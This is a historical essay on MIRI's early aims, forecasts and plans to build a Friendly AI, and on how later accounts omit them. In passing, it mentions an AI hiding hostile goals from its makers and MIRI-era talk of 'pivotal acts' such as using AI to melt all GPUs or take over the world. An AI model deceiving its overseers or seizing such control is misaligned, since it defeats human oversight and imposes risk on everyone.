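A large language model starts as a network with random parameters. Engineers write the code for the network and for a training procedure, which runs the network on much of what people have written. At each step the network predicts the next piece of text, and the procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Further training rewards answers that people prefer and solutions that pass a computer's checks. Nobody writes a module for grammar or cash flow, and researchers understand only part of what the network has learned.

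This is much closer to the "few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" that Yudkowsky rejected than to Aicore. Developers also use a great deal of human knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they don't enter it by hand as Lenat did. The best evidence against needing that knowledge was AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level at Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games. Yudkowsky said it supported his position. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for rapid progress by narrow tools. Developers have since found human text very useful for building more general tools, such as language models.

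Yudkowsky was much closer to the truth about programming. He called source code the natural domain of AI and expected AI to help programmers find bugs and search large programs before it could write software from ordinary instructions. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its software in May 2026. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how much of the important thinking Claude did.

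Language models took a different route from the one in the *Plan*. They learned to write existing languages such as Python from examples, without Flare, the self-optimizing compiler or a hand-built codic cortex. Yudkowsky had thought there was "no way" people could program in ordinary language before that compiler existed, because the programs would run too slowly.

Elisson would have improved itself by editing the code it thought with, but a language model's abilities are mostly in its parameters, which it can't improve just by reading and rewriting them. It can help write the software that trains its successor, but someone then has to run the training, which takes a lot of time and computing power. AI can still speed up its own development this way, but that is harder to do unnoticed in a basement.

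### Which safety arguments depend on hand-coding

An argument about the dangers of AI depends on hand-coding if it fails for a trained network whose reasoning its developers cannot read. Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal to limit the number of unchecked changes an AI could make to itself is a clear example. Each training step changes billions of parameters in a large network at once, and no programmer could say what a single change means. Developers can still pause training and test the network, but those tests check its behaviour rather than its design.

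The hope that a careful team could choose an AI's goals directly also depends on hand-coding, and so does the fear that a lone programmer could start an intelligence explosion with one clever idea. A trained network's goals, if it has any, come from its training, and its makers can influence them but can't write them in directly. One clever idea might still make training much cheaper and give a small group a large advantage, but the group would probably need far more computing power than Yudkowsky assumed.

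Other arguments depend on an AI's abilities and goals, not on how it was made. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. An AI with bad goals could hide them from its makers whether they had programmed or trained it. Competition gives developers a reason to cut corners with either method. Abandoning hand-coding therefore does little to weaken the claim that superhuman AI would be dangerous.

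Training AI instead of writing it by hand makes the problem worse in one respect. If Yudkowsky was right in 2013 that friendliness is hard to add afterwards, his warning applies strongly to trained networks, but the people who train them can no longer use his remedy of starting with a Friendly architecture. His 2001 worry that cheap computing power would let people build minds they did not understand also fits present systems better than it fits Aicore.

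### Did early writers think AI would misunderstand human values?

The argument that human values are too complicated to specify is the hardest to classify. If programmers have to write an AI's goals, they need a function that takes a description of any outcome and returns how good it is. People value many things and make many exceptions, so this function looks very hard to write. A simple substitute could be disastrous. For example, an AI that maximised smiles might produce them in some extreme way that nobody wants.

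Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models have made this problem easier than MIRI expected. OpenAI's GPT-4 could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones when asked, and he expected that AI would soon do this about as well as people. Developers could then use the AI's answers as the function that nobody had known how to write.

Barnett distinguished such a function from an AI that merely understands human values. An AI that understands them might lie about them or refuse to answer, whereas a function gives its users a value for any outcome. He claimed only that MIRI had expected human values to be hard to write down in a usable form. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them, or that MIRI had expected superintelligent AI to misunderstand them.

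Yudkowsky replied that it was a mistake to read his old work as saying that a superintelligence would find people hard to understand. Barnett answered that he had never claimed it said this. Others on MIRI's side addressed Barnett's actual claim. They argued that the hard part had always been finding goals that stay good when a very powerful AI pursues them as far as it can, rather than recognising that one should call an ambulance for a woman in labour whose car has a flat tyre. Soares added that choosing something worth pursuing was less than a fifth of the alignment problem.

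Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "human values". Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people give when asked. MIRI often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, as in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. GPT-4 is good evidence that a machine can learn people's ordinary judgements from text, but much weaker evidence about judgements nobody has made yet.

The early documents support MIRI on whether AI would understand people. In 2001 Yudkowsky was already planning for an AI that could hide hostile thoughts from its programmers, which it could hardly do without understanding people. His 2004 proposal also required an AI that understood people. In 2013 he estimated that specifying the goals was only a tenth of the work of building a Friendly AI, so Soares did not invent his low estimate to answer Barnett.

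Barnett still has a good case about writing down values. People who expected to program an AI's goals had reason to think that even ordinary human judgement would be hard to put into a computer, and training on text has made that much easier. It is still unknown whether a learned function would remain reliable if a far more capable AI searched for outcomes that scored highly on it. The function might match human judgement in every familiar situation and still give its highest score to a strange outcome that no one had considered.

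## What later accounts keep and leave out

MIRI is open about its original goal. In the first entry on its history page, it states that Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the institute "with the goal of accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". This is probably the most awkward fact about its origins, since the organisation now wants such work to stop.

So later writers have not simply forgotten the early beliefs, though they may have dropped some of them. One way to find out is to look for the same five items in each account:

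- Early dates: the years in which the founders, or the writers they drew on, expected superhuman AI.
- The nanotechnology race: the argument that AI had to arrive before weapons made with molecular nanotechnology.
- The aim to accelerate: the founders' wish to have superhuman AI sooner.
- Building after 2003: the institute's continuing intention, after its turn to alignment, that it or a close equivalent would build the AI.
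- Hand-coded AI: the assumption that people would design and program the AI's mind.

Two of the accounts are MIRI's own, the history page and the 2024 strategy statement. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gives a chronology of early ideas about AI as a danger, which Muehlhauser compiled under the name lukeprog while he was the institute's executive director. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) is an academic history of the field. The other four are versions of Wikipedia's article on the institute. *Yudkowsky* (2005) is a copy that a blogger posted in November 2005, and Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* is another blogger's copy from April 2011. A third copy, from August 2018 or later, has the institute's present name, and the last version is from 2026.

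This is a small, hand-picked sample, and half of it consists of versions of one article from different dates. It favours reference works and accounts by people close to the institute. It contains no popular books or press profiles, so it is a poor guide to what the general public has read.

In the table, "present" means that a newcomer would learn the item from the account, and "partial" means that they would learn only some of it or have to infer it. The marks for Burden et al. apply to their history of the years up to 2014.

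| Account | Early dates | Nanotechnology race | Aim to accelerate | Building after 2003 | Hand-coded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, history page | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| MIRI, 2024 statement | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Muehlhauser, 2012 | Absent | Ends in 1993 | Ends in 1993 | Ends in 1993 | Ends in 1993 |
| Burden et al., 2023 | Partial | Absent | Present | Partial | Absent |
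| Wikipedia copy, 2005 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Wikipedia, 2011 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Wikipedia copy, 2018 or later | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Wikipedia, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |

### The hurry and the reason for it

Five of the seven accounts that cover the founding mention the aim to accelerate AI. No other item appears in as many. Burden et al. write that the institute began with a mission of building safe advanced AI and only later shifted away from trying to "actively create or speed up the onset of advanced AI".

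Wikipedia's editors added this aim fairly late. In 2005 and 2011 the article described the institute as wanting to make AI safe, with nothing about wanting it sooner. The aim appears in the first sentence of the copy from 2018 or later, with citations to a 2014 *Financial Times* article and two articles from 2015, one in *The New Yorker* and one from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies. If the citations are accurate, readers of two well-known publications could have learned about the founding aim more than ten years ago.

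None of the accounts includes the race with nanotechnology. In 2024, MIRI attributed the founders' hurry to their belief that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Burden et al. attribute the mission to the enormous good that such an AI could do. Someone who read only these explanations would think the founders hurried out of optimism, and would not learn that Yudkowsky also feared nanotechnological weapons.

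This omission is at least twenty years old. According to the 2005 copy of the article, the institute's main donors were transhumanists and futurists who saw rogue AI as a greater threat than biological, nuclear or nanotechnological weapons. Five years earlier, in the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had ranked nanotechnology as a greater threat than AI. The article left out this change, and the fact that fear of nanotechnology had been a reason for founding the institute.

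Muehlhauser's chronology does include a similar argument, made by Moravec in 1988. Moravec conceded that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but thought people had little choice about building them. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would eventually threaten humanity anyway, and that a culture could survive such dangers indefinitely only if it grew fast enough. Muehlhauser summarised this as a reason to rush towards AI so that people can use it against other existential threats. The same summary would fit the *Plan*, with nanotechnological weapons in place of the asteroid. But the chronology stops seven years before the institute's founding, so its readers don't learn that the founders reasoned in the same way.

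### Forecasts without their predecessors

No account in the sample gives a year in which the founders expected superhuman AI. The 2005 copy of the article comes closest, reporting that Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins accepted that people could create a seed AI "within the next few decades" with enough effort and resources. This is much harder to prove wrong than the institute's 2001 guess of about 2008 or 2010, because it couldn't be tested before about 2030 and claims only that a seed AI is possible.

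Readers can easily misread later changes of forecast when an account leaves out the early dates. MIRI records in the 2017 entry on its history page that its leaders became more concerned that smarter-than-human AI might arrive in the relatively near future. It added in a footnote to the 2024 statement that such AI might be only a few years away and that it "no longer seems likely" to be thirty or more years away. A newcomer would reasonably conclude that the institute had always expected a long wait and then shortened its forecast as AI improved.

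This leaves out the 2001 guess, which was only seven to nine years ahead. By 2013 Yudkowsky was talking about AGI projects thirty years away. He wasn't making a forecast, but this suggests he had come to expect a longer wait. Later the forecasts became shorter again. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate for AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6. Most expected it in less than ten years, and one expected it in 52.

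The typical forecast date was therefore about as many years away in 2023 as it was in 2001. The two forecasts are not strictly comparable, because the 2001 guess was about the institute's own AI and the 2023 poll was about AI built by anyone. Still, someone who knew both would be less likely to see the 2023 figure as the institute's first serious alarm.

Muehlhauser and Burden et al. both repeat warnings from Vinge's paper but leave out the dates in its forecast. Muehlhauser uses the argument that people could not physically confine a superintelligence, because it would think so much faster than its guards. Burden et al. use the remark about the extinction of the human race.

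Burden et al. do give a date from Kurzweil, who "confidently" put the singularity in 2045, and they describe him as much more optimistic than Vinge about people's ability to control AI. Vinge and the institute were worried about extinction and were also willing to give dates. Because Burden et al. leave out Vinge's date, a reader might think that predicting the year was typical of enthusiasts.

Muehlhauser limited his chronology to new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe and explicitly excluded other material, such as attempts to predict when AI would arrive. In the comments Wei Dai, another member of LessWrong, doubted that the work had been worth Muehlhauser's time, since knowing who first had an idea does little to help people decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and show how often people reach the same conclusions independently.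 Including forecasts would have helped reduce hero worship, because the dates the pioneers predicted are among their easiest claims to check.

The later Wikipedia copy says that MIRI's researchers doubt the view of "singularity advocates like Ray Kurzweil" that superintelligence is "just around the corner". It cites a 2015 article in *The Atlantic*, and the researchers may well have been sceptical by then. But the date the institute guessed in 2001 was about twenty years earlier than Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, and Kurzweil was one of the institute's directors in 2011, according to Wikipedia. By 2026 the editors had replaced the sentence with a milder one about MIRI's doubts in 2015 that anyone could forecast AI reliably.

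### Four versions of one article

Over about twenty years, the Wikipedia article's editors changed their description of the institute's purpose and their explanation of why the institute gave up Flare, the programming language it had meant to use for its seed AI.

| Version | The institute's purpose | Why Flare ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | To develop a theory of Friendly AI and implement it "as a software system" | The institute decided that inventing a language showed "an ignorance of the theoretical foundations" |
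| 2011 | To "develop safe artificial intelligence software" and raise awareness of AI's dangers and benefits | The institute put more focus on Friendly AI |
| 2018 or later | "Originally to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence", but since 2005 to manage its risks | No mention of Flare |
| 2026 | To identify and manage the risks of AI, with the aim to accelerate it in the history section | No mention of Flare |

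The editors added a mention of the aim to accelerate AI and removed nearly everything about building it. The 2005 article describes an organisation preparing to write software and "tentatively planning to use C++ or Java" for a full-scale implementation. In June 2004 the organisation had published *Becoming a Seed AI Programmer*, a kind of job description meant to attract a development team.

The 2005 copy is also the only account in the sample that makes clear the assumption that people would code an AI by hand. According to its summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI would lack complex tendencies such as arrogance, competition and empathy unless people had "painstakingly programmed" them into it. By 2011 the article no longer had this passage, and a reader could infer the assumption only from the words "artificial intelligence software" and a short description of Flare.

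The 2005 and 2011 explanations for the end of Flare suggest different histories. In the 2005 version, the institute had misunderstood what building an AI requires, but it still intended to build one and had picked other languages for it. In the 2011 version, it turned from Flare to the problem of making AI friendly, which sounds like a move from programming to safety. Both could be true, since the institute thought it needed a theory of Friendly AI before it could write the program. But a reader of the 2011 version would have little reason to think the programming was only on hold.

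The 2005 copy isn't reliable in every detail. It says the institute shelved Flare less than a year after the July 2001 launch, whereas Timelines dates the cancellation to 2003. It also gives the founding date as 22 July 2000 instead of 27 July. Parts of it read like publicity, such as the phrase "yet another strong showing" about a conference, so somebody close to the institute may have written them.

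However, it agrees with the Singularity Institute's own statements about the plan to build AI. In May 2004, the institute used its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, to ask donors to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary while he worked on the theory of Friendly AI. It called this theory "the cornerstone of our AI project" and said it "must be sufficiently complete before the project can responsibly begin". MIRI's date for the turn to alignment had already passed, but the institute still planned to build AI once the theory was ready.

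According to the copy from 2018 or later, the institute began by trying to accelerate AI "but focused since 2005" on its risks. The word "but" suggests that one purpose replaced the other, though an organisation can focus on the risks of AI and still intend to build one. In November 2005, the same article still described a plan to write the AI in C++ or Java.

Burden et al. came to the subject when large trained networks already dominated the field, and their description of Yudkowsky's early work could mislead a modern reader. They describe a Friendly AI that uses "Bayesian reinforcement" to refine its idea of friendliness from experience, which sounds more like how developers train AI now than like a hand-coded AI. They also write that deep learning has made it clearer what advanced AI could look like. This implies that earlier writers knew less about what kind of system to expect, but it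 doesn't indicate that the institute had planned to write one by hand.

### The missing decade

The accounts usually leave out the forecast dates and the years when the institute worked on alignment while still planning to build AI. They less often leave out the founders' wish to build it.

For 2006 to 2012, MIRI's history page covers Yudkowsky's essays, the LessWrong community that grew out of them, and the Singularity Summit. For 2013 to 2018, it covers mathematical research and workshops. These activities took up most of the institute's time, but the page leaves out Yudkowsky's 2011 video and the 2013 bylaws.

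In its 2024 statement, MIRI described its goal "throughout its history" as ensuring that the long-term future goes well, while its approach had "varied a lot". That goal is broad enough to cover building an AI, studying how to make one safe, and campaigning to stop everyone from building one. It fairly describes what the founders ultimately wanted, but it makes the shift from building AI to trying to stop it look like a change of method within one constant mission.

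One phrase in the statement comes close to describing the later plan to build. MIRI wrote that until recently it had much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", meaning that somebody would build an aligned AI and use it to stop dangerous AI projects from spreading. The table has "absent" here because only readers who already knew the 2017 plan would be likely to recognise it, and a newcomer would have no way of knowing who was supposed to build the AI.

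Burden et al. come closer to the record by admitting that they don't know when the institute stopped trying to create or speed up advanced AI. They also place the change after their account of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, so readers would at least not assume that the institute gave up its plan to build AI in 2003. But they too treat creating an AI and making AI safe as alternatives, although for about a decade the institute saw safety work as preparation for creating one.

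Longer reference works preserve more. Timelines quotes the institute's tax forms, which still gave its purpose in 2006 as creating a self-improving AI. Readers have to notice for themselves that this was three years after the turn to alignment. By contrast, the EA Forum's entry on MIRI opens with the later mission of developing "formal tools", the founders' names and a list of grants, including more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy.

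### What critics keep

Garfinkel's 2022 post on deferring to Yudkowsky includes the failed forecast dates and the fear of nanotechnology, which the accounts in the table leave out or only hint at. Garfinkel was writing as a critic, but he also reported that Yudkowsky had come to criticise his own early plans.

The LessWrong review of Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson also keeps early material that institutional histories usually leave out. It covers the institute's 2006 fundraising to build AI and the two men's assumptions about how people would build a mind. Both posts were about whose predictions had been right, which required going back to the early claims.

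The astronomer Martin Rees made an older kind of criticism in *Our Final Century*. He placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. Burden et al., who report this, consider his scepticism perfectly reasonable because the early claims had no formal theory or observations to support them. His comparison doesn't depend on any particular date, and a reader would learn little from it about what the institute intended to do.

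These few examples can't show what critics do in general, but someone could easily write a misleading account of 2000 and 2001 using only true statements. They could report that the institute wanted to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible and expected to succeed by about 2010, without mentioning that Yudkowsky was already designing safeguards by June 2001.

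## Why the early dates and aims were forgotten

A LessWrong discussion from late 2025 is the best-documented case of people in AI safety forgetting the field's past. People who had followed MIRI for a decade or more disagreed about whether it had ever planned to build a superhuman AI, although the plan was only about twelve years old. They compared memories and produced old documents, and one of them reworded his claim as a result.

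### The dispute on LessWrong

Wei Dai (2025) wrote *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* to show that MIRI's plan of about 2013 was a bad one. He had opposed the plan since 2004, when he suggested that the institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and studying ways to enhance human intelligence. In the first version of his post, he said the plan was "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world" in order to reduce existential risks.

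Dai argued that the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because a small team could miss a hidden safety problem. In his view, a team careful enough to realise this would never run its AI, which made the plan pointless, and running it anyway would be reckless. He also objected that MIRI was relying on its own controversial moral philosophy, that success would put enormous power in a few hands, and that most of the world would not have trusted MIRI with that power. He thought the plan had inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race too.

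Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied, partly as devil's advocate, that any project to build superintelligence would have most of these problems, even a democratic international one, so Dai needed to compare the plan with its alternatives. He also distinguished the plan to build AI from Yudkowsky's talks and introductions, which had helped bring one of DeepMind's founders into the field. Byrnes guessed that DeepMind's founders had never expected MIRI to build powerful AI, and so had not been racing against it.

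Most of Dai's objections apply only if MIRI meant to build the AI itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that this had been its main plan. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. As he remembered it, they were trying to make technical progress on alignment, create a public research field, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions about AI. He said the four or five years when MIRI kept most of its research private might be an exception, but he understood that period much less well.

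Others produced evidence for the plan:

- One commenter linked to *Creating Friendly AI* and a mailing-list post, both from 2001.
- Another reposted Yudkowsky's 2011 video about the institute's mission to build a Friendly AI.
- Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, found Muehlhauser's 2013 footnote about who Yudkowsky expected to create Friendly AI.
- Taylor also pointed to MIRI's articles on task AGI and pivotal acts, and recalled discussions at its office about using AI to melt all GPUs, the chips that run AI. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, her colleagues told her the act had to be much bigger.
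- One participant remembered MIRI deliberately switching, in about 2016, from an AI that would steer the whole future to a more limited one.

Habryka did not think the articles on pivotal acts showed that MIRI planned to carry one out. He saw "a huge enormous gulf" between trying to take over the world and advising someone who is going to build a very powerful AI anyway. He often gives such advice himself, and thinks the builder should ideally have as much legitimacy as possible.

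The distinction matters morally because a group that plans to build a world-changing AI adds a danger of its own and imposes it on people who never agreed to it, while a group that advises other builders may only be reducing a danger that already exists. It also matters for the history, because an article about what a task AGI should do is equally good evidence for either intention. Taylor accepted this at least in part, saying that MIRI had encouraged pivotal acts in general and that it was unclear how far it meant to carry one out itself.

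The video and the footnote are much better evidence, since both are about who would build the AI. They support Dai's claim about Yudkowsky up to 2013. Habryka's doubts are strongest for the years after that, which are the years he witnessed. Dai suggested that MIRI's staff had differed in their intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the most influential and the keenest to be personally involved in building a world-altering AI.

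Both men changed their views slightly. After rereading some of the old discussions, Habryka was more convinced that there had been a real debate, in which a number of people had argued for "just going and building it". He also thought MIRI's private research might have been an attempt to build an aligned AI. But he still objected to describing a plan to take over the world as common knowledge.

Dai had temporarily taken the post down to look for more evidence. He changed "to take over the world" to "world-altering", which removed the phrase Habryka disliked most but kept the claim that MIRI planned to build the AI. He remarked in a footnote that what had been "common knowledge" on LessWrong twelve years earlier now took "hard-to-find evidence" to establish.

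This is probably true of regular readers of the site. In the summer of 2013, a LessWrong post could refer to MIRI's "FAI Endgame" in its title and discuss whether a small team would know when to stop. It is less true of outsiders, since Karnofsky still had to ask about MIRI's intentions that October, after questioning its staff for more than two years.

The remark also suggests that the early dates and aims were forgotten partly because people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. Muehlhauser mentioned Yudkowsky's expectation in a footnote, as background to a change in the bylaws, and neither man had any reason to prove it to readers in 2013. Once the people who remembered had moved on or changed their minds, little remained except passing mentions.

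People now dispute what Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, used to believe about AI, as they do with MIRI. In a popular December post on LessWrong (2025), Yudkowsky invited readers to contradict his account of Open Philanthropy's past beliefs. The post drew 92 comments.

### Texts their author disowned

On his home page, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. He explains that he has been online since he was quite young, and says he doesn't share this other person's opinions.

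Such a notice can keep a text out of later histories even while the text is still online, because someone researching the institute may see the notice and skip the old essays. Critics who do quote the essays may have to argue that quoting them is fair. In the comments on Garfinkel's 2022 post, for example, one of Yudkowsky's defenders compared citing his views from 1999 to digging up a person's high-school essays. Writers can avoid that argument by starting their histories a few years later.

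In the notice, Yudkowsky specifies which years to disregard, but not which ideas. In an earlier version, he called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and described 2002 and 2003 as "an iffy call". A LessWrong reader responded by asking which ideas he had abandoned and what had replaced them. The question is a good one because the years up to 2001 include both the race against nanotechnology and *Creating Friendly AI*, with its safeguards against an AI that turns hostile.

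Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of *The Plan to Singularity* that much of it had become obsolete, and repeated the warning in several later places. A reader who stopped there could think he had given up on building a seed AI, when he had only changed his method.

Yudkowsky disowned what he wrote before 2002, which could explain why later accounts leave out the forecasts and the race with nanotechnology. But if this were the main cause of the omissions, those accounts would also leave out his wish to accelerate AI, which comes from the same years, and keep the intention to build it that he expressed in the 2011 video. They often keep the wish and leave out the intention.

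Yudkowsky may have disowned the texts without meaning to mislead anyone. He labelled them instead of denying that he wrote them, and readers of the notice at least learn that he used to hold different opinions. On the same page he calls the word "Singularity" obsolete and admits that he needs to "get around to reorganizing this website". Part of the confusion may come from his not having done so.

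### Originals that moved or disappeared

The early documents are scattered. One surviving copy of the *Plan* is on an outsider's mirror of old text files. The passages about 2021 from "Staring into the Singularity" are in someone else's reproduction, and the most informative early version of the Wikipedia article is on a blog. The person who reposted the 2011 video did not know when Yudkowsky had recorded it.

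All of this makes the history slow to check, though still recoverable. During the 2025 dispute, Dai complained that it had taken him 30 to 60 minutes to find one old comment by Yudkowsky, even though he knew roughly what he was looking for. Someone who had never heard of the plan to build AI would have no reason to search.

A document's survival may have depended on its contents as well as on who copied it. The one sign of this is that MIRI's website has a copy of *Creating Friendly AI*, so people who start there will find the institute's early safety work before they find its founder's argument for haste.

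An innocent explanation is that the institute may have kept only its own publications. It published *Creating Friendly AI*, a technical work, whereas the *Plan* is a personal manifesto that Yudkowsky wrote half a year before the institute existed.

Lost originals also can't explain the earliest omissions. The 2005 copy of the Wikipedia article leaves out the race with nanotechnology, only five years after Yudkowsky published the *Plan*. Whoever wrote the article knew about Flare, which appears in the *Plan*, so they probably didn't lack information about the institute's early projects.

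### A change of name

The institute's renaming in 2013 also made its early texts harder to find. A search for "MIRI" mostly returns texts from after the change, so readers looking for earlier ones need to know that the organisation used to be called the "Singularity Institute" or "SIAI". The old name is also misleading now, since most people associate "singularity" with Kurzweil.

LessWrong's biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky* illustrates how the institute's change of name affects later accounts. It describes him as a research fellow of MIRI, "which he co-founded in 2001". He and the Atkinses incorporated the institute under its old name in July 2000. The date is only a year off, but it separates the founding from the *Plan*, which also dates from 2000.

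The institute's change of name in 2013 may have made its old documents harder to find, but the forgetting had already begun. If the new name were the main cause, accounts from before 2013 should preserve much more than later ones on every subject, but the evidence is mixed. By 2011, Wikipedia's editors had removed most of the description of the plan to write an AI, and they added the aim to accelerate AI only after the renaming.

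### Histories learned from summaries

Most people in AI safety arrived too late to remember the institute's early years. Byrnes, while defending the plan, noted that he had not been around at the time. Another comment in the thread suggested that MIRI might have switched early on from a Friendly AI to a limited one, but added, "I don't know the history."

Even people who read the original texts could come to see a proposal as a thought experiment if they missed the surrounding conversation. One researcher entered the field in about 2011, after reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. He had the impression that an AI that takes over the world was mainly a hypothetical for testing designs, since a design that would go badly wrong in that role was probably unsafe for smaller tasks too. He did believe there had been a real plan to build one in about 2004, but he didn't know when Yudkowsky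 had changed his mind.

People were also confused about MIRI's current aims. The same researcher recalled several recent conversations in which he said that someone should fund work on enhancing human intelligence, and the other person mistakenly replied that MIRI was surely doing that already.

An omission can spread when newcomers rely on summaries. One writer shortens the history and the next shortens that version, so facts can drop out without anyone deciding to omit them, and they return only if someone goes back to the originals. We would therefore expect errors and gaps to recur in accounts by different people, and those who check old claims directly to recover more. Both are true here. MIRI, Wikipedia's editors and Burden et al. all leave out the race with nanotechnology, while Garfinkel, who went back to the essays from 1999, includes it.

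AI systems now write some of these summaries. During the dispute, Dai asked the search service Perplexity to reconstruct MIRI's strategy over time, using his post and its links as a starting point. The resulting summary is better than most short histories in one respect: it says that well after 2003 the institute still intended to build a Friendly AI. But its account of the founding period, from 2000 to 2003, leaves out nanotechnology and every forecast date, and relies instead on MIRI's 2024 explanation that the founders expected a superhuman AI to be moral.

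The machine's report also cites Dai's 2025 recollection to support the claim that the institute planned to build AI, although Dai had commissioned the report to investigate that history. His recollection has some independent value because he quoted his own words from 2004. Still, a later reader could easily count his post and the report as two separate sources.

### A conversion in 2003

In its short account of its early history, MIRI describes moving from trying to hasten superhuman AI to trying to make it safe. This account is easy to remember and mostly true, but it encourages readers to think that MIRI's interest in building AI ended, and its interest in safety began, with that change.

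Readers' explanations tend to make the break look sharper. Someone who answered the question about Yudkowsky's "obsolete" writing wrote that Yudkowsky had once thought he should build a superintelligence whether or not moral truths exist. If they exist, it would discover them, and if they don't, nothing would be lost whatever it did. According to this answer, he then saw that intelligence alone couldn't guarantee good behaviour, because a superintelligence could have a small component that reversed its goals, so that it used the same intelligence to minimise value instead of maximising it.

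The reader added that this was also when Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI". But he was already using the term in April 2001, so it is older than the change if the change came in about 2003, as MIRI's account suggests. When a story has a single turning point, people tend to attach details like this to it. Such a story also makes it hard to describe Yudkowsky's position, since by June 2001 and for at least ten years afterwards he both feared that most AIs would be deadly and intended to build one.

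The conversion story predicts what accounts will leave out more specifically than the age or availability of documents does. Accounts shaped by it should include the founders' wish to accelerate AI, because without it there is no conversion, but omit that they still intended to build AI after 2003, because that contradicts the conversion. MIRI's history page, its 2024 statement and the later versions of the Wikipedia article all fit this pattern.

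Dai described two turning points instead of one. In his account, Yudkowsky first wanted to accelerate AI because he thought it would have good goals by default, then wanted to build a Friendly AI that would steer the future, and later preferred a limited AI. This account includes the decade missing from the version with one turning point. It still omits nanotechnology, even though Dai was writing specifically to correct the historical record.

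### Details that no longer explain anything

A short history usually includes whatever helps readers understand the present. MIRI now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, so such a history has reason to mention its early warnings but not its early programming languages. In a 2026 introduction to a policy proposal, MIRI says that it has been warning about extinction "for over two decades" and that policymakers have learned of the danger only recently.

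The statement is accurate, since Yudkowsky was writing about extinction by unfriendly AI in 2001. Few readers would expect a text about international policy to cover what else the institute was planning that year. But someone who reads only this statement will think the institute has always tried to stop others from building AI.

This kind of selection should remove beliefs that led nowhere, such as the fear of nanotechnology and the assumption that programmers would code AI by hand. A writer with 300 words has little reason to explain either belief, and doing so properly would take up much of the space. Longer works should keep more of these beliefs, and *Timelines* does preserve the institute's old statements of purpose. But Burden et al. had room for hand-coding and the race with nanotechnology in their academic history and left out both.

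Arguments can also be forgotten when the plan they addressed is abandoned. Dai thinks his objections to building a Friendly AI are little known because MIRI and its supporters argued against them while defending the plan. When MIRI later gave up the plan, mainly because alignment had proved so difficult, nobody had to concede that the other objections were good. According to Dai, LessWrong's readers remembered that alignment is hard but never absorbed the case against a small group deciding for everyone.

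### Reasons to stay silent

People may also have left out the early dates and aims deliberately, because they were embarrassing. An organisation asking governments to halt AI could lose credibility if its readers learn that its founder expected to build a superhuman AI by about 2010. Researchers who want academics to take them seriously and donors who have funded the field have similar reasons to avoid the subject.

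Yudkowsky thought about presentation from the start. In a section on "spreading the right memes", the *Plan* proposes giving the full idea of the Singularity to programmers and Internet tycoons and a milder version to other technology enthusiasts. He answered "maybe" to toning down introductory pages and printed material to avoid causing panic. He saw no point in toning down the more advanced websites, because he expected opponents to accuse his side of plotting the end of humanity whether or not it admitted to anything.

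This shows that he was willing to tell some audiences more than others. It is weak evidence about why writers left things out years later, and he published the whole scheme, including the section on presentation.

Other evidence counts against deliberate silence. MIRI's history page opens by stating the aim to accelerate AI. Muehlhauser published the compromise over the bylaws while he was executive director. In his 2021 essay on forecasting, Yudkowsky quoted the 1999 prediction of "nanowar, before 2015" and a seed AI that transcends in 2020.

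Yudkowsky gives a different reason for his reluctance in the same essay, which is partly a dialogue. A character based on Muehlhauser says that the failed predictions of "a certain teenaged futurist" ought to be acknowledged somehow. Yudkowsky's character agrees that this is fair but dislikes the idea. He doesn't want to imply that nobody can forecast well because he once forecast badly, and he finds it distasteful when people use their own youthful errors to lecture others. He may hold this principle sincerely and also benefit from it.

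If embarrassment were the main cause, insiders should omit more than outsiders do. The surviving accounts don't clearly show this, since Burden et al. and Wikipedia's editors leave out much the same things as MIRI. But they may have got their information from MIRI, in which case MIRI's choices about what to omit would also leave gaps in their accounts, even though they had no stake in the matter.

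A partial confession could serve an organisation's reputation better than silence. Admitting a mistake it corrected in 2003 makes it look honest and able to learn. It is more awkward to admit that it was still planning to build a world-altering AI ten years later, especially if it now wants to prohibit everyone else from building one. An organisation protecting its reputation in this way would leave out the same facts as one that sincerely believed the conversion story.

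### Knowing how things turned out

People also tend to remember the past in the light of what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. He didn't tell one group how the war had ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

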